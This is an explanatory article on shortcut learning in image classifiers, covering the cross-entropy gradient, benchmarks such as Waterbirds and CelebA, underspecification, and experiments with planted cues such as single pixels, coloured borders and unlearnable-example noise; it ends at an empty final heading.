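# How gradient training leads image classifiers to rely on spurious cues

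## Image classifiers, loss and back-propagation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cow or camel. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, large formulas whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers collect pictures, label each with the right answer, and run gradient descent, which changes the numbers little by little until the program's answers match the labels. The finished classifier can end up using any pattern that improves the match, including patterns that have nothing to do with what the label means. If the cows in the collection mostly stand on grass, green ground is such a pattern, which researchers call a spurious cue or shortcut. A classifier that relies on it works well while the pattern holds, but can fail on a picture of a cow at the beach.

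### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is trained on a labelled dataset, which is a list of images, each paired with a label. The program receives each image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels comes to 150,528 numbers. The label is one entry from a list of classes, such as "cow", and the dataset contains no outline of the animal or definition of a cow.

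A network turns the pixel values into a guess at the label through a chain of transformations called layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before it:

f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …)

Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

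Suppose a half-trained network with two classes receives a photograph of a cow on grass and gives "cow" a score of 0 and "camel" a score of 1. The exponentials are 1 and 2.718, so the probability of "cow" is 1/3.718, or about 0.27. The cross-entropy loss on this image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which comes to 1.31. Had the network given "cow" a probability of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01; at a probability of 0.01 it would be 4.6, so confident mistakes cost by far the most. The loss on the whole dataset is the average over its images, and that average is the number that training lowers. (With two classes, the loss on an image depends only on the correct class's score minus the other one. This difference is the margin, −1 in the example, and it is negative whenever the network is wrong.)

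### One training step

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the training step that image classifiers still use. They tested it on networks small enough that they could print one with all its weights. They measured error by squared differences instead of cross-entropy, which changes only the formula at the output.

The step begins with a forward pass, in which each layer computes its outputs in turn, from the image at the bottom to the scores at the top. It then computes the error at the output, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each score changed. For softmax with cross-entropy, this rate is the probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cow photograph gives 0.27 − 1 = −0.73 for "cow" and +0.73 for "camel", so a slightly higher cow score would lower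 the loss and a slightly higher camel score would raise it.

The backward pass carries these rates down through the network by the chain rule of calculus. Write s for the weighted sum inside a unit, and a for the output of a unit in the layer below that feeds into it through the weight w. Then

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s · a

so the effect of a weight on the loss is the error at its upper end times the activity at its lower end. The lower unit usually feeds several units above, and its own effect on the loss is the sum over those connections:

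∂L/∂a = Σⱼ ∂L/∂sⱼ · wⱼ

Multiplying ∂L/∂a by the slope of the lower unit's non-linear function gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's weighted sum. For the common function mentioned above, the slope is 1 if the sum was positive and 0 if it was negative. The same steps then apply to each lower layer in turn, down to the pixels. One backward sweep gives the derivative for every weight in the network, and the full list of these derivatives is the gradient.

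In the last step, gradient descent moves every weight a small distance against its derivative, w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w, where ε is the step size, or learning rate. Suppose one unit just below the output responds to green in the lower half of the picture, and its output on the cow photograph is 0.8. The derivative for its connection to the cow score is −0.73 × 0.8, about −0.58. With a step size of 0.1, that weight rises by 0.058, and the weight from the same unit to the camel score falls by 0.058. These two changes alone would raise the probability of "cow" on this photograph from 0.27 to 0.29 and lower the loss from 1.31 to 1.25. A unit that responded to horns and had the same output would get the same update.

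People often use "back-propagation" to mean the whole learning procedure, including the weight changes. Rumelhart and colleagues used the name this way, although their text derives the gradient first and then presents gradient descent as one way of using it. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) says the word originally meant only the technique for computing the gradient. This narrower sense is useful for studying shortcuts because it separates back-propagation, which computes the gradient, from the optimiser, gradient descent, which uses it to change the weights. An engineer could get practically the same derivatives, and so practically the same classifier, by nudging each weight in turn and measuring the loss again, but this would take far longer. A different optimiser can arrive at different weights from the same derivatives. So if training favours grass over horns, the reasons lie in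 the data, the loss, the design of the network and the optimiser, not in back-propagation.

In the 1986 experiments, the weights were updated after each full pass through the training cases. This is too slow for large collections of images, so the usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images and updates the weights after each batch. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on 4,795 bird pictures in batches of 128. They ran 300 passes through the data, with about 37 steps per pass.

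### Core features, shortcuts and groups

A cue is any property of an image that a network could use to predict the label. Cues differ in predictivity, which is how reliably they indicate the label, and in availability, which is how easily a network can extract them. The core feature is the property that the labelers meant the label to describe. A shortcut is a cue other than the core feature that predicts the labels in the training data but can fail elsewhere.

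The standard illustration is a thought experiment about cows and camels from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A training set might contain 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. The core feature is the animal's appearance, and the shortcut is the ground. The agreement rate, ρ, is the share of training images in which the shortcut points to the correct label, here 950 out of 1,000, or 0.95. The majority groups are cows on grass and camels on sand, and the minority groups are cows on sand and camels on grass.

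A classifier that uses only the ground gets 95% of these images right and every minority image wrong. Its worst-group accuracy of zero shows this failure. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that the classifier handles worst.

These definitions depend on the word "meant". Whoever labels a photograph "cow" would probably accept the shape of the head or the pattern of the hide as a reason for the label, but not the meadow. The dataset doesn't record that judgement. The line between intended and unintended cues can also be blurry, so it matters that the definition of a shortcut also requires a cue that can appear without the label or be missing when the label applies.

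### Why an ordinary test misses the shortcut

Engineers normally shuffle their images, set some aside, train the classifier on the rest and report its accuracy on the images they set aside. This test can detect a network that has only memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because shuffling gives the test images the same mixture of cows on grass and camels on sand. The ground-only classifier scores about 95% on them, and so does a classifier that uses the animal and errs on one image in twenty, whatever the ground. Only a shifted test set, in which the shortcut is related differently to the label, can distinguish the two. If half the cows and half the camels are on each kind of ground, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 50% and the second's stays at 95%.

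Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a small example with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. On a test set with the same layout all three do well, and no accuracy figure can show which of them a network has adopted. The three-layer network in the example turned out to use position. Once the positions no longer matched the classes, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. (The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, the usual kind for photographs, applies the same weights across the whole image and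 could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

When the agreement rate is below 1, a same-source test contains some minority images, and someone who separated them by hand would see the failure. But the overall average hides that failure, and a person would have to suspect the ground before thinking to sort the images by it. When the agreement rate is exactly 1, the test contains no minority images.

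On real photographs the gap between the two kinds of test can be large. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. It misclassified 19% of images from the locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations in the same region. They also give examples in which a commercial tagging service labelled cows correctly in a pasture but left "cow" out of its top five tags when the cows were on a beach. The well-known cow example rests on a handful of pictures, while the camera-trap figures come from tens of thousands.

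The idea is much older than neural networks. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans answered sums with taps of his hoof. In 1904 a commission that included a psychologist, a veterinarian and a circus manager investigated and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could, and 2 of 35 when he could not. He was reacting to small, involuntary movements that people made as the taps reached the right number. In effect, the commission had run a same-source test, and Pfungst had run a shifted one. Geirhos and colleagues list the Clever Hans effect as a precursor to their work, together with research in statistics and computer vision under names such as covariate shift and dataset bias. Their contribution was to argue that a range of failures, from missing cows that were not on grass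 to detecting pneumonia by recognising the hospital, were cases of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule, and call the property that the rule uses a shortcut feature.

### Three benchmarks

Much of the research uses three datasets in which the shortcut is known in advance. The simplest is Colored-MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so the digit agrees with the final label in only 75% of images. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% of one part of the training data, 90% of the other, and 10% of the test data. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images, where random guessing would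 give 50%. This result needs some care in interpretation, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, and a network that minimises its training loss ought to use it. The proportions also differ between papers. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), for example, introduces three further variants.

Waterbirds is closer to the cow example, because the core feature is fully reliable. Each bird's species determines its label. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

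Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the label and the person's sex as the shortcut. This shortcut occurs naturally in the photographs. The counts below are from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Benchmark | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
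| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains, on average, one or two waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after ordinary training. They weighted the average by the group sizes in the training data, so 97.3% is roughly the accuracy they would have measured on test images from the same source as the training data.

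In CelebA, a single agreement rate between gender and hair color is not very informative. Women make up 94% of blond people but also 52% of everyone else, so being a woman is weak evidence for blond hair. Being a man is strong evidence against it, since 98% of the men in the training set are not blond. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group, blond men. Only 180 test images show blond men, so the standard error of that group's accuracy is almost four percentage points, and a smaller difference between two methods could be due to chance.

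## Why the loss cannot tell the intended concept from a matching cue

### The label as a number

For the cow photograph in the previous section, the error at the cow score was −0.73, the predicted probability of 0.27 minus a target of 1. With two classes, the gradient for every weight in the network contains this difference. Let z be the cow score minus the camel score, p the probability that the network gives to "cow", and y the label, written as 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Then for any weight w in any layer,

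∂L/∂w = (p − y) · ∂z/∂w

The factor ∂z/∂w is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. Both it and p depend on the pixels and the current weights, and changing the photograph's label would change neither. The label affects the update only through y, which is one or zero. If the label had been "camel", the error would have been 0.27 instead of −0.73, and every weight would have moved in the opposite direction, a little over a third as far.

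With more than two classes, the label becomes a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single one in it. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that numbering ten kinds of clothing from 1 to 10 would impose an order they don't have. One-hot codes are all equally far apart, so a cat is as far from a dog as from a chicken. *Improving Model Training via Self-learned Label Representations* (2022) calls the code "rather arbitrary" because it discards any relation between the categories. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which richer targets, including vectors from the language model BERT and spectrograms of the spoken class names, improved performance. But even a richer target doesn't indicate which part of the picture the label refers to.

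Renaming the classes, even to nonsense words, therefore does not affect what the network learns. If someone swaps the words "cow" and "camel" throughout the dataset, and also swaps the starting weights that lead to the two scores, every prediction and update is the same as before, with the two classes exchanged. Training then ends with the same network, except that its two outputs are swapped. Because the starting weights are random, the swapped set was as likely as the original.

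### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labelled A, or a blue circle, labelled B. One network classifies by colour, another by shape, and a third by number of corners. If all three give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every training image, they have exactly the same loss, about 0.01. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training images, so it is the same however much the networks differ on other images.

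Adding a red circle to 99 of the original images would give the two networks different average losses. If the circle has the label B, the colour network gives that label a probability of 0.01, so its loss on that image is 4.6. Its average loss over all 100 images rises to 0.056, while the shape network's stays at 0.010. If the circle has the label A, the shape network's average rises to 0.056 and the colour network's stays at 0.010.

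Without the red circle, a person who meant "red" by A and a person who meant "square" would have produced identical datasets. The same training run would give both of them the same classifier, and its label for a red circle would be wrong for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues make this point about their stars and moons, where nothing in the training images showed that people meant shape and not position.

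Real photographs and their labels can also fit more than one intended concept. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting bird pictures by habitat, which would make the background the core feature and the bird the shortcut without changing any image or label. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, add that colour or texture may be the right feature to use for traffic signs or some medical images. They call the difference between the information in a dataset and what the task requires the underspecification gap.

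Collecting more images doesn't necessarily help the loss distinguish the intended concept from a matching cue. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a million more such images would still leave colour and shape equally good at predicting the label. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large photograph collections usually contain many shortcuts, and that many of these come from natural relationships, such as cows grazing on grass.

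Training can favor one of two rules even when both have the same loss. The factor ∂z/∂w differs between cues because it depends on how each cue appears in the pixels and on the design of the network. Teney and colleagues tested this with collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. They trained an ordinary two-layer network on collages in which every tile indicated the label, then tested it on collages in which only one tile did. It scored 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, the level of guessing, when it was any of the others.

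This kind of network could not use all the collage tiles equally well, though. When only the vehicle tile was informative during training, it reached just 68.6% accuracy. It could reach 92.4% with the house number, which ordinary training ignored. Teney and colleagues also trained eight networks together, penalizing them for responding to the same changes in the image and for responding to unnatural ones. After some fine-tuning, the best of these networks scored 90.9% on the house number and 81.4% on the clothing, so gradient training could produce classifiers that used those tiles, although ordinary training did not.

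### How far a shortcut lowers the loss

When the agreement rate is below 1, a classifier that uses only the shortcut can't reach zero loss, and it is possible to calculate how close it can get. On average, a classifier does best by reporting the true probabilities, a result that Dive into Deep Learning derives from Gibbs' inequality. Take the 500 cows and 500 camels of the earlier example, with ρ = 0.95. A classifier that uses only the ground should give a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually stands on it. Its average loss is

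−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.199

A classifier that ignores the picture gives each class a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. A classifier that uses only the ground and gives its predicted class a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.199, which is 71% lower. Three quarters of that remaining loss comes from the 50 minority photographs. Overconfidence would increase the loss to 0.240 if the classifier gave a probability of 0.99 instead. The reduction from using the ground alone is 53% at an agreement rate of 0.9 and 92% at an agreement rate of 0.99.

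The same calculation shows which cues give a lower loss in different training sets. The table lists the lowest average loss a classifier could reach using each cue without memorising individual images.

| Training set | Shortcut alone | Core feature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares and blue circles (shape intended) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.423 | 0.562 | 0.354 |
| Cows and camels, ρ = 0.95 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 |

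In the squares and circles example, the shortcut matches every label, so the data cannot distinguish it from the intended concept. Under some definitions, such a cue would not be spurious because it predicts the label so well. Steinmann and colleagues reject this view because the strength of a cue's correlation with the label does not affect whether anyone intended the classifier to use it.

In Colored-MNIST, the core feature, the digit, matches the label in only 75% of the training images, while the colour matches it in 85% on average. When both cues point to the same class, that class is the label 94% of the time. When they conflict, the colour matches the label 65% of the time. The best predictor for these data uses both cues but follows the colour whenever they disagree, so minimizing the loss favours the colour over the intended concept.

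*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and gives a medical example. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous. If their suspicion rests on information that isn't in the photograph, such as the patient's history, the ink improves the best possible prediction. A better optimiser would only make a network use the ink more effectively.

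In the cows and camels example, the core feature (the animal) predicts the label perfectly, but the shortcut (the ground) does not. Given the animal, the ground adds no information about the label, so the best predictor ignores it. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) places Waterbirds and CelebA in this category. The loss ultimately favours the core feature, in the sense that it can reach zero using the animal but not using the ground alone.

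A network can also bring the training loss to zero by using the ground to classify the 950 majority photographs and memorising the other 50. Puli and colleagues produced this outcome with a linear model and 1,000 training examples. One input always gave the correct label. A second input, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and gave the correct label in about 90% of cases. The remaining 298 inputs were noise. The training loss fell to around a billionth, yet accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time.

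### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that image classifiers can memorise random labels. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so no cue in the pictures could predict the label of a new image. A convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy on the test images was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings, and training took a small multiple of the time needed with the true labels.

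They also scrambled the pixels, first with one fixed rearrangement for all images, then with a different one for each, and finally replaced the photographs with noise. The networks fitted these data too. They proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n images with d pixel values each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 values, that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the network in the experiment had.

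The result means that a training loss near zero is no evidence that a network has found a concept, or even a shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks used the remaining signal and still fitted every wrong label. A network that classifies most images by the ground and memorises the exceptions would be doing something similar.

The results surprised the researchers because the usual theory attributed good performance on new images to limits on what a model could fit. Later work has made the results less surprising. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained this way still learn something about the images. Their weights align with the directions in which the images vary most, which explains why training on random labels can sometimes help a network learn real ones afterwards. *Deep Learning is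 Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduced the main pattern with much older methods, including a polynomial with a penalty on its higher-order terms. This polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise.

Wilson argues that a very flexible model can generalise well if it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data. Wilson sees support for this in theorems that bound a model's error on new data by its training error plus a term that grows with the size of the compressed model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, are not convinced by such appeals to simplicity. Many models fit the data perfectly, so the training algorithm has to choose among them, but how simple a single model looks depends on the language used to describe it. Classical theory connects the simplicity of a whole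 class of models to good performance, but they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of a single model.

Shortcuts remain a problem whichever side is right, because these theorems only cover new data from the same source as the training set. A rule that labels an image "cow" whenever the ground is green has a short description and does well on such data, so a preference for simple solutions does not protect against it.

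### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

If many classifiers fit the training data equally well, small random differences in training might decide which one it produces. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out images from the same source as the training data. To test this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

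The copies were then tested on stress tests, test sets designed to check a particular kind of behaviour. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict which copies would do best. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies labelled 51% of the images differently, compared with 16% on the ordinary test. Thirty larger networks, pretrained on a far larger collection, were more accurate throughout, but their results still varied more on the stress tests than on the ordinary test.

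The evidence from medical images was weaker. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in accuracy on different skin types, but chance could explain much of that variation.

These experiments establish that the ordinary test leaves some behaviour undetermined, but not that most of that behaviour depends on the seed. On ObjectNet, the 50 copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy was common to every copy. That shared drop came from what the copies had in common: the data, the loss, the architecture and the optimiser.

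Changing the seed can also fail to produce classifiers that rely on other features. Teney and colleagues worked with microscope images of tissue from several hospitals and retrained only the last stage of a network. Across seeds, accuracy at a new hospital stayed close to 68.4%. When they forced a dozen classifiers to use different features, the best reached about 82%. They needed labelled images from outside the training hospitals to identify it, because accuracy at the training hospitals did not show which classifier would do well elsewhere.

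D'Amour's result has since become a concern when researchers compare methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of medical-image classification papers had more than a 5% chance of claiming a false improvement. That estimate left out differences between seeds, and including them means researchers need more evidence to call one model better than another.

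### Counterexamples and architecture

Training still exerts some pressure towards the intended concept. If a classifier uses only the ground, with ρ = 0.95, its loss is 0.05 on a cow on grass and 3.0 on a cow on sand. Using the animal's shape more would lower the loss on the second photograph without raising it on the first. Every minority image adds pressure of this kind, although its strength changes during training.

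Training pushes the classifier towards any feature that helps it label the cows on sand correctly. That feature could be the animal's shape, but it could also be a fence post that happens to appear in one photograph, or another shortcut that the cows on sand share. Similarly, a red circle labelled B rules out colour as the rule but not the number of corners. A counterexample eliminates only the rules it contradicts, so the training set has to include examples that contradict the unwanted rule.

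Architecture also affects how well a network classifies new images. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network of similar size on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, without random cropping or a penalty on large weights. Both reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but on the test images the convolutional network scored 85.75% and the fully connected one 52.39%. The difference came from the assumption, built into the convolutional network through its shared weights, that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Training on randomly cropped copies of the images, which conveys a related assumption through the data, raised the convolutional network's test score to 89.31%.

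A model can also learn such an assumption in training instead of having it built into its architecture. Wilson cites the finding that vision transformers, which lack convolution's strict weight sharing, can learn to treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do.

These assumptions about images in general make some rules easier to learn and others harder, which often helps on natural photographs. But they contain no information about what a particular label means. Convolution, for example, makes both cows and grass easier to recognise anywhere in the frame.

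## Experiments with cues planted in the training images

Nobody has a complete list of the cues in an ordinary photograph collection, so it is hard to show which of them a network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue. They assign each class a mark that has nothing to do with its objects, add the marks to the training images so that they match the class at a known rate, and train a network in the usual way. They then test the network on images with the correct class's mark, no mark, or another class's mark. A network that relied only on the objects would score about the same on all three.

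### A patch in the corner of a digit

Patched-MNIST is one of the simplest planted datasets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a version whose classes are low and high digits, as in Colored-MNIST. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels, about 1% of the image, is in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones, so the agreement rate is 0.95. In the test set, half of each class has the patch, so a network that relied only on the corner would do no better than chance. Removing the patch doesn't remove the cue, because an empty corner is itself evidence for a high digit.

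Lim and colleagues split the output of a small convolutional network into components, ranked them by how fast training learns them, and mapped the pixels that each component is most sensitive to. The components learned fastest responded to the patch, for reasons explained in the next section. These maps don't measure how often the network's answer depends on a component.

In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) tested which of two cues a network relies on when either one identifies the class. They drew artificial black-and-white images in three classes, with both cues in every image. One was a scatter of dots, which were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corners. The other was a combination of three small symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. A fully connected network trained on both cues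 scored 97.5% when both were present, 96.2% on the dots alone and 33.3% on the symbols alone, which is what guessing would give. The same kind of network reached 100% on the symbols when it was trained only on them, although this took 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the dots.

Wolnitza and Dellen then made the dots misleading in 23% of the training images. Accuracy on the symbols alone rose to 85.0%. On test images with the same share of misleading dots, the new network scored 87.1% and the old one 75.6%. Those averages imply that the old network got only 2% or 3% of the images with misleading dots right, and the new one a little over half. So the misleading images pushed training towards the symbols, but the new network still relied partly on the dots, even though the symbols were always right. The size of the effect may be partly due to using a fully connected network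 when the symbols could appear anywhere in the image.

### A single pixel

Networks can learn to rely on a cue far smaller than a patch. Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The pixel's position and colour were the same for every image in a class and different for each class, so the agreement rate was 1. They trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, on the marked images after pretraining on ImageNet. Both networks were then almost perfect when the right pixel was present and at chance, 10%, when it was absent. When the pixel belonged to another class, accuracy was zero. The zero is the most informative result, because a network that gave the object any weight would have got some of these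 images right.

A fixed pixel is an unusually regular cue. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, varied the pixel's position and colour from image to image around an average for each class. Accuracy was again nearly perfect with the cue. Without it, accuracy fell close to chance, though ResNet-101 remained somewhat more accurate than VGG-16. When the cue contradicted the label, accuracy fell to chance or below. Other optimisers and several standard methods for preventing overfitting gave similar results.

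Learning about objects, either beforehand or at the same time, did not stop a network from relying on the pixel. One VGG-16 first learned to classify unmarked CIFAR-10 photographs with nearly 90% accuracy. After it was then trained on marked photographs, it scored zero on images whose pixel indicated the wrong class and near chance on unmarked ones. In another run, only three of the ten classes had a pixel. The network learned the other seven from the pictures, again with nearly 90% accuracy, but scored below chance on the three marked classes once the pixel was removed, presumably because it had learned that an unmarked image belonged to one of the other seven.

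All of these runs used a pixel that was present in every image of a marked class. When only 90% of the training images had it, accuracy on unmarked images was around 70%, well above chance but still about 20 points below normal. At 70% of images there was still a gap. (The unmarked training images here lacked the cue but never contradicted it, so these percentages are not quite agreement rates.)

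People appear to behave differently from networks. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught both new categories and found that people kept to shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the category better. One reason could be that human vision filters out very fine detail early on. When the 2020 study replaced the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed edge detectors modelled on the visual cortex, the network relied much less on the pixel. However, its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to about 70%, and the filters would still have let a larger mark through.

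In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each image to make a dataset useless for training while people could still view the images. For each CIFAR-10 class, they searched all 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours for the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pixels, then applied it to every image in the class. A ResNet-18 trained on the marked images scored 15.56% on ordinary test images, compared with 94.01% after normal training. The pixel did not obscure the images' content, since a network trained on the original images labelled 99.52% of the marked ones correctly.

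Larger networks relied on the pixel no less than smaller ones. Wu and colleagues trained six versions of one design, ranging from 0.37 million to 146 million weights, and all scored between 14% and 22% on ordinary images. Two small vision transformers scored about 18%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 fell from 76.18% to 9.68%. Guessing would score 1%, so the network had learned something from the photographs.

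### Coloured borders at rising agreement rates

Most of these experiments used a perfect cue, which is rare in real collections. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) varied how often the cue agreed with the label. They drew a coloured border around CIFAR-10 images, with one colour for each class, and trained a six-layer convolutional network with about 288,000 weights. These are its scores on test images without borders.

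| Agreement rate | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the rate rose from 0.5 to 0.8, and by 48 points when it rose from 0.95 to 1. At 0.95, about 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had the wrong border, and those images made the difference between a mediocre classifier of objects and one that did no better than guessing. Even at 0.5 the border is a strong cue, because it matches the class half the time, whereas a guess among ten classes would be right one time in ten. The accuracy at 0.5 is therefore not a baseline for training without any cue.

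The shape of the curve is more reliable than the individual values. The figure for 0.95 is an average over four runs, with a spread of 2.3 points. It also depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers use to discourage overfitting. At the same agreement rate, results ranged from 26% to 69% depending on the amount of weight decay, and were best when it was weak. Very strong weight decay prevents a network from learning much, so the border only partly explains the lowest scores. Still, Malhotra and colleagues saw a similar effect when only some of the training images had their pixel. Weight decay then lowered accuracy on unmarked images instead of raising it.

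### Noise that lowers the loss

A planted cue can also be spread over the whole image, too faintly for anyone to notice. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, calculated such a cue by running gradient descent on the pixels. They solved

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the noise added to that image. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. In practice they alternated between training a network for a while on the noisy images and adjusting the noise to lower the network's loss further. They stopped when the network got nearly every noisy image right.

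Once the noise alone brings the predicted probability p close to the label y, the factor p − y in every weight's update is close to zero, so the updates are too small to teach the classifier much about the object.

Wu and colleagues compared this noise with their pixel on ResNet-18. To see what each network was using, they moved the cues to different training images and counted how often the network predicted the cue's class.

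| Training images | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Answers that follow a moved cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.96% | 94.01% | about 10% |
| With noise | 99.99% | 19.58% | 48.97% |
| With one pixel | 99.97% | 15.56% | 72.43% |

The last column probably understates the pixel's influence. The researchers added the difference between the pixel's new and old colours to other images, which doesn't exactly reproduce the colour that the network had learned.

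The two cues also responded to different remedies. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it, raised accuracy on ordinary images to 83.02% for networks trained with the noise cue but left it at 11.08% for those trained with the pixel cue. Setting a pixel to an extreme colour is a bigger change than the method allows for. Blanking out random squares of the images during training helped more with the pixel, giving 61.68% accuracy, compared with 25.83% for the noise.

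Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the noise without the photographs in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks Are Shortcuts*. They labelled each piece of noise with the class of its image and found that the noise was almost perfectly linearly separable, meaning that one weighted sum of the pixel values per class was enough to tell the classes apart. Such sums work far less well on the photographs. They then generated random linearly separable noise without using a network, and it ruined training about as effectively as the calculated noise.

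*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gave an example of noise that works without being linearly separable, so linear separability is not the whole explanation. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues also found that networks trained on unlearnable datasets had learned useful information about the objects, which they could recover by retraining the last layer. Huang and colleagues found that the protection weakened quickly when some of the training images were clean, much as the pixel and the border had less influence once they were no longer universal.

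### JPEG settings and camera traces

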